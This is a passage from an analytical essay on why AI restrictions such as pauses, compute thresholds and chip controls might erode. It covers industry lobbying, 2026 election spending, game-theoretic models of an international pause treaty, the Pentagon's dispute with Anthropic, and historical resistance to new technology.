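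In 2015, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, also political scientists, examined the opposite process, self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's own effects create pressure to weaken or end it. This can happen when a policy inflicts unexpected losses on people who are already organised. Hospitals, for example, might accept a pause expecting it to last two years, then turn against it in its fourth year. They would not face Olson's problem, because their trade associations already employ lobbyists.

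Politicians may also take advantage of voters' dislike of losses. People generally mind losing something they have more than missing a gain of the same size. A politician campaigning against a ban on medical advice from chatbots could remind voters of a service they used last year, while one campaigning against a pause on new models could only describe a service they had never tried. This would make a pause easier to sustain than a ban on existing uses, even if the pause gave up more value.

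Jacobs and Weaver also argued that a policy becomes more vulnerable when people develop alternatives to it. When a pause begins, officials may have no other way to deal with the danger. A few years later, researchers might offer a test that clears some models for release, which would let politicians end the pause without appearing reckless. Replacing the pause with this test would count as erosion only if the test looked convincing but failed to deal with the risk.

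Policies can produce feedback that reinforces or undermines them, which can make the effect of a reform hard to predict. In *Policy feedback and pathways*, Daugbjerg and Kay (2020) trace how scholars first studied policies that reinforced themselves and later gave more attention to those that undermined themselves. They add in their subtitle that change can lead to endurance and continuity to change. For example, a legislature that raised the limit on AI models every year as testing improved might keep some limit for longer than one that refused to change the original number.

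### Who gains from AI

Most people who benefit from AI resemble the users in the example. They are numerous, but few pay for a major service, and half would accept very little money to give up AI for a month. Most businesses still use AI too little to notice much loss if they didn't get the next model. Firms that build their own products on frontier models are an exception, as are data centre owners, who have paid for buildings and chips expecting demand to keep growing.

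Investors have much more at stake. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public. The entire American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025, although by some measures it has already passed $100 billion in 2026. At those valuations, investors must be expecting enormous profits from products that do not yet exist, which a pause would delay.

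Pressure against a pause could begin the day a government announces it, because share prices reflect what investors expect and could fall immediately. The output lost to a pause builds up more slowly, which on its own would suggest that a restriction is safest when it is new. A fall of a tenth in the value of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost their owners about $200 billion before the economy had lost anything. Those owners would notice the loss, know its cause, and have the money to respond. Once the companies are on the stock market, many ordinary savers will also own small stakes in them, though Olson's argument suggests that fund managers would be more likely to act than savers.

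### Lobbying

AI companies' lobbying is growing fast from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

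The newer AI companies account for much of the growth in lobbying spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, says that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Older technology companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

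These sums are small compared with what the companies could lose. At its third-quarter rate, the group of three would spend $30 million a year, less than a third of the cost of the hypothetical campaign that a single firm could profitably fund alone. The companies may think extra lobbying would achieve little, or they may not yet have faced a restriction expensive enough to justify it. In the second case, their current spending is weak evidence of how hard they would fight a pause.

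Lobbying totals are also a poor measure of pressure against safety rules in particular, because they count lobbying regardless of what the lobbyists asked for. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, and notes that some companies favour more oversight. Companies also lobby about government contracts and data centres.

### The November 2026 elections

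Election donations were much larger. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 elections. The money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to political groups that need not name their donors. By the time of the elections, much of it was unspent or had gone to purposes other than campaigning. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate seats at $79 million.

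The donors disagreed about regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses a slightly lower total, attributes $27.9 million to groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million to groups that want more. Most of the money in these elections was therefore on the side of more regulation. That is hard to reconcile with a complaint in POGO's article on lobbying by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

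The table sets out the main networks and their results, mostly from Gage's account.

| Network | Aim | Main backers | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one national law overriding state laws | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Lost its three competitive bets; won mostly in safe seats |
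| Public First | Binding rules for companies developing frontier AI | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Stronger regulation; making AI companies' money a liability for candidates | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten of the candidates they opposed lost |

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his support. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Defeating Bores therefore did not get Leading the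 Future a friendlier candidate.

Its spending then became much more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The largest sum spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, which two pro-industry groups spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

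Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, which makes the groups' influence hard to judge from these results. Public First's record seems to reflect that swing more than its own influence. In one Florida district, Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, backed the winning Democrat, while Public First, which favours stricter rules, backed the Republican. Most of the ten losing candidates whom the other two groups had opposed were also Republicans, but the national swing can't explain the loss of one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California.

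Election money can influence legislators by frightening them, even if it doesn't change who wins. The cryptocurrency industry used this method before AI companies copied it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto groups spread small sums among candidates who were almost sure to win, which rewarded allies and produced an impressive record of victories. In 2026 the main crypto network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. White argues that crypto groups' influence in Congress depends largely on fear, and that defeats have reduced it. The same probably applies to Leading the Future, which had $20 million left and said it would return in 2028. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

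The elections were a poor test of whether companies could remove a restriction that was costing them billions. Congress had not imposed a pause, so the industry was spending to prevent possible laws, and voters had not lost any benefits that they might want back. If five firms faced losses on the scale of the worked example, they could spend many times $27.9 million and still spend far less than they were losing. But they would be trying to win over voters who had just shown little enthusiasm for candidates linked to AI.

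### Companies that ask for rules

The worked example assumes that all five firms want the restriction lifted, but in practice the heads of leading AI companies often ask for regulation. In September 2026, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* reported that the industry's warnings were growing more urgent but that the president and Congress were in no hurry to act on them. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* shows that speakers at a G20 meeting that month were divided. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged governments to establish safety testing for AI, while Elon Musk criticised European rules for holding back technology and American officials asked other governments to rely on existing laws wherever they could.

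Economists have long been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. His examples included limits on the weight of trucks, which helped the railways. An AI law could work the same way. If testing a model cost $50 million, a company worth $1 trillion could easily afford it, but a start-up with $20 million could not enter the market.

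Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that self-interested groups often need sincere allies. His example was the laws that stopped shops selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal drink while the shops were shut. In 2023 Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, casting people worried about safety as the Baptists and the executives who stood to gain from regulation as the bootleggers. He also has a stake, as an investor in AI companies and one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

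Carney (2026) takes a harsher view than Stigler in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that the companies don't need to capture the regulations because they created them. Companies might also want a mild national law to prevent stricter ones, or to replace a patchwork of state laws.

AI executives who call for regulation may be sincere. An executive who thinks AI is dangerous may believe that slowing down alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. A law that binds every company would remove that problem, so she can reasonably call for regulation while building models as fast as she can. Some of the money fits this explanation. Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers, and much of its support comes from one of them, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First's associated nonprofit, although Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use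 of its gifts on elections. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also helped fund a group that sided with Public First. Employees who give money to elect people who would regulate their own company are probably worried about the technology, though all of these contributions could also have a commercial motive.

Looking at which rules a company supports may be more informative than trying to judge its motives. Testing and licensing tend to favour the leader, because it can best afford them and they let it keep its lead. A pause tends to hurt the leader, because rivals can catch up with its last model while its next one waits. A leading company's support for a pause is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support for licensing would be, or than a trailing company's support for the same pause. Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt, and announced his own AI company,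 xAI, that July. This doesn't prove he had a commercial motive for signing, but a pause would have been useful to him.

A company's reasons for supporting a restriction may matter less to the restriction's survival than how the company spends its money. A leading company that supports a testing law is unlikely to fund a campaign against it, and may defend it against smaller firms that want it repealed. That support could keep the law in place after it stops being useful. A pause would have fewer leading companies behind it, and the company with the best unreleased model would have the most to gain from ending it.

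## Foreign rivals, military value and falling training costs

A company that wants to end a pause has a better argument if a foreign rival never started one, because pausing alone costs a country more and protects it less. Suppose the restriction in the earlier example, which costs $200 billion a year and prevents harm worth $300 billion, is an American pause. If half the danger comes from the models of a rival country that doesn't pause, the American pause prevents only $150 billion of harm. If $50 billion of business also moves abroad, the cost rises to $250 billion, and the net gain of $100 billion becomes a net loss of $100 billion.

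Matthew Barnett's comparison with tax havens helps explain why. Most governments would like every country to tax capital at a reasonable rate, because that would protect their revenue. But a country that sets a very low rate attracts capital from all the others, and the more firmly the others hold to their rates, the more it attracts. Barnett thought a country that broke a worldwide AI ban might become richer than all the others combined within a decade.

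Governments have made some progress on tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. In January 2026, under American pressure, they agreed to exempt US multinationals from its main provisions. An AI agreement that survived by exempting American companies would achieve very little.

The comparison with tax havens is too pessimistic in one respect. Almost any small country can become a tax haven, because it needs little more than a law and some office space. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and unusual expertise. Few countries have all three, so a ban is easier to police, at least until training gets much cheaper.

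### The security argument against regulation

Many officials believe that any limit on their own country's AI helps its rivals. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in both the United States and China. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

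Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, thinks the belief depends on three false assumptions. One is that a country can turn a brief speedup from deregulation into a lasting lead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so he thinks it foolish to give up safety rules permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. This is a good reason not to expect much from deregulation, but it is less reassuring about a pause, because a country with a lead of a few months could lose it by stopping for a year.

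Another assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Against this, Abiri cites research on environmental rules, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness, and companies that say clear rules help them plan. This argument may hold for testing and reporting requirements, but it doesn't defend a pause, whose purpose is to slow development.

The last assumption is that moving faster makes a country safer. Abiri argues that weaker rules would make it easier for hostile groups to get help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that a race would eventually push countries into using systems they could not control. He is most convincing about dangers from a country's own models. But American safety tests can't stop a terrorist from using a Chinese model, which is why the rival's behaviour matters so much.

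Abiri believes the security argument persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If he is right, refuting it may do little to reduce the pressure it creates. The Washington Free Beacon's opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* shows how easily the argument can be used against a new proposal, in this case a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States. The article argued that "unilateral disarmament does not work", particularly for a country already under constant cyberattack that needs AI to find and fix its own weaknesses.

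The same article rejected a treaty because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Heninger saw that record more favourably, but a treaty between two leading AI powers could fail as soon as either cheated.

### A model of an agreement between rivals

The economist Li Gan has tried to work out how long such a treaty could last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up ideas the leader has already developed. In simplified form, its monthly progress is:

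a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap between the two countries' capabilities, and δ, about 10.6 per cent, is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. At first, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up. If research speed is constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where G is the gap when the leader stopped. In Gan's full model this takes twelve months, twice the original lead, so the leader could pause alone for up to a year without falling behind. It could slow down for much longer, since it would need to devote only about 0.86 per cent of its computing power to more capable models to stay ahead.

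The model's results partly support both sides of the security argument. If both countries race, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80 per cent. A twelve-month pause by the leader, during which it keeps doing safety research, cuts that to 29 per cent. But a domestic rule that caps the monthly risk from the leader's AI systems raises the chance from 80 to 97 per cent, because the cap slows the leader most when its systems are very powerful, which lets the unrestrained follower catch up. A rule that makes one country's AI safer can therefore make the world more dangerous, as critics of regulation fear, but other kinds of restraint, such as the pause, still greatly reduce the risk.

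Gan then considers an agreement in which both countries stop developing more capable AI and continue safety research. Each could cheat by advancing in secret. He gives each country a score of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully scores 3.2, and the one it deceives scores 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had kept the agreement.

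Monitoring helps because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. The cheat then gets only the 1.0 that comes from a race. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32 per cent. With fairly modest inspections, the agreement can therefore deter a government that weighs expected gains against losses, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

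Inspections also cost money. Each country values cooperation 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Inspectors who have three months to discover cheating instead of a year must search four times as intensively for the same chance of success, at four times the cost. With Gan's figures, the most that either country will pay buys enough monitoring only if there are at least 6.89 months to respond.

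### Why the time to respond gets shorter

The time available shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep adding chips and data centres, which they may use for existing models and safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because extra computing brings diminishing returns. A secret project that begins two years into the pause starts from the same models as one that begins on the first day, but it has four times the research capacity and so catches up much sooner.

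The table gives Gan's results for the main example, a proposed pause of 36 months. Racing is worth 1.0 to each country throughout.

| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
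| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation remains worthwhile until month 18.9. After that, each country would rather race than pay for the monitoring that cooperation requires. The leader is still as far ahead as it was on the first day, so a government that watched only the visible gap would have no warning that the agreement was about to fail.

Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
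|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Equal safety research makes the pause itself safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the 36 months. By month 31.8, the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up.

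These dates come from illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he chose the monitoring costs too. The results also depend on the assumed risks, which are fairly mild in the scores above. When Gan used the much higher risks from his simulation, cooperation was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a country that discovered cheating would find a race too dangerous to join, so its threat to restart would not be believable. With a lower set of simulated risks, cooperation ended almost as soon as it began.

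Gan's model also assumes that the leader loses its position once a cheating follower passes it. In his simulation, though, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. Cheating is therefore worth the risk only if a country can use a temporary lead, for instance by winning a war or disabling its rival's computers. Any prediction of erosion based on this model depends heavily on that military value, and nobody knows how much a few months' lead would be worth.

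The model still suggests that very long pauses would be hard to sustain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Cooperation lasts less than five years in all of Gan's examples, so the two governments would need monitoring that got cheaper, or agreements that got more valuable, as the pause went on.

The governments could instead agree to stop adding chips. That agreement would be more stable, since in Gan's model the time to respond shrinks only because computing power grows. But it would also have many more domestic opponents, because the same chips run the AI that people already use, and a freeze would give up the growth of those services as well as the next generation of models.

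### How a compute threshold loses force

A restriction can also erode without anyone cheating or changing the law. Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a stated number of calculations, called a compute threshold. Regulators like thresholds because computing power is easy to measure before a model exists. But algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lets companies reach the same ability with fewer calculations each year.

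*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that this efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. A law that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would then miss new models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

The change is large enough to affect who can train such a model. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do in training, a thousand of them would need almost eight years to complete 10²⁶ operations but only about eighty days for 2.8 × 10²⁴. Inspectors looking for enormous data centres could easily overlook a thousand chips.

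Hardware gets cheaper as well. Barnett noted that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He calculated that even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back to its old level within about a decade.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the 10²⁶ threshold has already become less effective. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. He warned that a rule based on 10²⁶ operations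 alone could miss quite capable models.

This is a problem for treaties too. The AI Futures Project's plan would let countries publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of computers large enough to exploit them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that groups of computers outside the inspectors' reach might soon be large enough, or might be already. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its best ones may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The statement shows that much frontier progress can happen below the threshold, but not that all of it can.

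Models with downloadable weights make the problem harder, since nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public release. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If America alone paused, developers abroad might match its last released models within a few months. Passing them would probably take longer, because there would be no newer American models to learn from. The same effect gives Gan's leader a year instead of six months.

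### Would progress slow down during a pause?

Heninger expected algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries. The sixfold estimate comes from years when investment was rising fast, so it could be a poor guide to progress during a government-ordered pause. If efficiency only doubled each year, the cost of training a given capability would take about five years to fall by a factor of 36, instead of two years at the sixfold rate.

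Heninger's case is also stronger because many improvements in method help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a technique makes a very small run only 1.1 times as efficient but a large one four times as efficient. A threshold bans the large runs, so the gains available below it could be smaller than sixfold. Researchers would also find it harder to discover methods that work only at the banned scales.

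Barnett, however, argued that better methods come mostly from small experiments and from papers freely available online. To stop methods from improving, governments would have to police what researchers say to one another. AI may also replace some of the people who leave. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. A pause that left existing models in use would still allow them to be used for this research, unless it also restricted what they could work on. Heninger's point therefore seems stronger for the AI industry of 2023, when he made it, than for today's.

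Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, a tenth of the level it called a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of progress. Regulators would have to halve the threshold every four or five months to keep covering the same capabilities.

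Each cut to the threshold would also subject more developers to the rule, including smaller companies and eventually universities, and give them a reason to oppose it. If nobody cuts the threshold, the law stops affecting most companies, and they have little reason to seek its repeal. A compute threshold may therefore remain law for decades because it no longer restricts anything, and someone who counted only repeals would mistake it for a lasting restriction.

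Limits could instead depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A company could not get around such a limit by training more efficiently, because the better model would have a lower loss. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its models much more capable without lowering their loss.

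### Secrecy and chip controls

Military value creates restrictions as well as pressure to remove them. A government that thinks AI could decide a war has good reason to keep its best models secret and to stop rivals from buying the chips they need. Such restrictions can last while the same government refuses to limit its own developers.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe a future in which the US government takes this approach to its conclusion by running a national project to dominate AI. They think the project would limit the spread of dangerous models but carry a high risk of war and of losing control of AI. They would prefer governments to build the ability to halt frontier AI worldwide, and see controls on specialised chips as one possible tool. The same inspections and records could support either a national project or a worldwide halt.

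In Gan's model, restrictions on the follower also let the leader pause safely for longer. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends the leader's longest safe pause from 12.0 to 13.4 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better secrecy, extends it to 15.2 months. Secrecy has a larger effect because the follower in this example gets most of its progress from the leader. But secrecy could make a treaty harder to verify, since inspectors have to see some of what each side wants to hide. Gan does not include this effect in his calculations.

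The United States first restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that complied with the rules, and the government restricted those a year later. Nvidia then produced an even weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, but that summer it agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. It also scrapped a worldwide system of chip controls that President Biden had approved in his last days in office.

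The largest loosening came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against H200 licences with case-by-case review, required independent testing of the chips and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in America.

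Pressure to tighten the controls continued. Later in January, a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block such sales. In June the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, making Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for less than three weeks. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also have banned exports related to AI computing power.

Chip controls fit the erosion argument fairly well. They impose a large loss on one company, which had a strong reason to lobby against them, and officials loosened them even though fear of China had not eased. Supporters of the sales also made a security argument, that China would otherwise build a chip industry that did not depend on the United States. But the controls have lasted more than four years, and the January rule still barred sales of Nvidia's best chips. The outcome looks more like the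 concessions and exemptions Peltzman predicted than like collapse.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces can also directly pressure a company that restricts them. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* describes these two uses as the central issues in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

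In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department. OpenAI said its contract ruled out similar uses, but it accepted the wording about lawful purposes that Anthropic had refused.

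Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled in its favour on 27 August. She held that the military could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by stopping contractors from doing unrelated business with it (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Kelley (2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation (*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

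A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case. It found "ample support" for the designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

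Anthropic kept its restrictions, so in the narrowest sense they did not erode. But a supplier's conditions bind an army only while no comparable supplier will accept looser ones, and the department found another supplier the same day. It also used the powers of the state against a company that had limited itself, which no lobbyist can do. Other companies will have noticed the consequences of Anthropic's refusal, whatever the courts eventually decide.

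The dispute was about how the military uses AI, but a pause on training would raise a different problem. Legislators might exempt military work to avoid a fight with the armed forces. But the department buys models that companies train mainly for civilian customers. To keep the military supplied with frontier models, the exemption would have to cover the training runs that the pause was supposed to stop, or the government would have to pay for separate ones.

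## Organised opposition from people who lose by AI

Investors, armed forces and most AI companies have reasons to want looser restrictions, but truck drivers, illustrators, therapists and people who live beside a planned data centre may want tighter ones. Many of them form a concentrated opposition, a fairly small group whose members each expect to lose a lot.

A hypothetical data centre would be worth $2 to each of 100 million AI users but would cost each of 500 nearby households $20,000 in noise and lower property values. The users would gain $200 million in total and the households would lose $10 million, but the households will be the ones at planning meetings. Sam Bowman, who edits the magazine Works in Progress, told 80,000 Hours that building projects often follow this pattern. Residents object because their only other option is usually to accept being slightly worse off.

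Opponents can also stop a data centre by blocking just one of the approvals it needs. If it needs five and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each, its chance of getting all five is 59 per cent. But a developer who fails in one county can apply in another. With three equally promising counties, the chance of building in at least one is 93 per cent. Local opponents can therefore win often without much affecting how many data centres are built. This assumes that the counties decide independently, though, and a statewide freeze would stop all three applications at once.

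### Theories of who blocks new technology

Before the Industrial Revolution, people who stood to lose from a new machine could often stop it. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey calls this the technology trap. In Aviva Investors' interview *The Technology Trap* (2019), he said that craft guilds had strong political influence and would not tolerate anything that threatened their members' jobs. Rulers usually sided with the guilds because they feared unrest. According to FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of Frey's book, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology as late as the early nineteenth century.

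Frey (2019) argues in *The Technology Trap* that mechanisation eventually made people much richer but devastated many workers at first. He expects resistance mainly to machines that replace workers, not to those that make workers more productive. *Book review*, an online essay on his work, objects that the line between the two is blurry. A machine that helps each worker produce more will also eliminate jobs if customers don't want the extra output. The line is blurry for AI too. A translator may welcome a program that doubles her speed until her clients realise they need half as many translators.

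*Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) showed how voters in a democracy could choose to ban new technology. In its model, people live for three periods and must spend two of them working with a technology before they can become managers in it. Older people who have made that investment vote against the next technology, because it would draw away the young workers they hope to manage. Young people have no old skills to protect, so they vote for it. Whether the economy grows or stagnates depends on how many people have old skills at the start.

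A later version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), describes a long cycle in which people who gained from the last innovation get the next one prohibited, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy. If AI followed this pattern, a restriction might last about as long as a career, far longer than most proposed pauses. The 1992 paper's real-world example is typesetting, where skilled workers delayed the move to computers. In Britain, print unions largely kept computers out of national newspapers until 1986, when Rupert Murdoch moved his titles to a new plant in east London and dismissed thousands of strikers.

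The model assumes that the winners cannot pay the losers, and Krusell and Ríos-Rull acknowledged that allowing payments might fundamentally change its predictions. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, built their theory around this problem, asking why a group powerful enough to ban a technology doesn't allow it and tax the gains instead. They also noted that people who lose only money have rarely stopped a major economic change. The Luddites, for example, failed to keep out the machines that took their work.

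Their answer is that groups block technology when it threatens their political power, because a group that loses power can no longer collect the tax. In their model, a ruling group blocks a new technology if:

(q − s)T + Π − sR > C

Here T is the value to the group of holding power, Π is its profit from the old technology, and R is the tax it could collect from the new one. The group keeps power with probability q if it blocks the new technology and s if it doesn't. C is the cost of blocking.

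Suppose power is worth 50, the old profits are 10, the possible tax is 15 and blocking costs 2. If a group is certain to keep power either way (q = s = 1), the left-hand side is −5, which is below the blocking cost of 2, so the group allows the technology and taxes it. If the group would keep power 90 per cent of the time by blocking but only 60 per cent of the time otherwise, the left-hand side is 16, which is above 2, so it blocks.

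Acemoglu and Robinson used this theory to explain the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, but the Russian empire had only 501. Landowners in all three countries stood to lose from industry. Those in Britain and Germany did not resist because they expected to keep their political power, while Russia's rulers feared that industry would bring political change. The tsars changed course only after losing the Crimean War. Acemoglu and Robinson called parts of this account speculative. In a later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), they found that foreign threats may make rulers less willing to block technology, which fits the way American officials invoke China.

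The theory was about ruling elites, but it also applies to unions, whose power comes largely from being able to stop work. A union that accepted yearly payments in return for allowing AI that could do its members' jobs would have no way to strike if the payments stopped. People can rely less on a promise of later compensation as AI gets better at replacing them, so a union might reject an offer that looked generous.

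### Data centres

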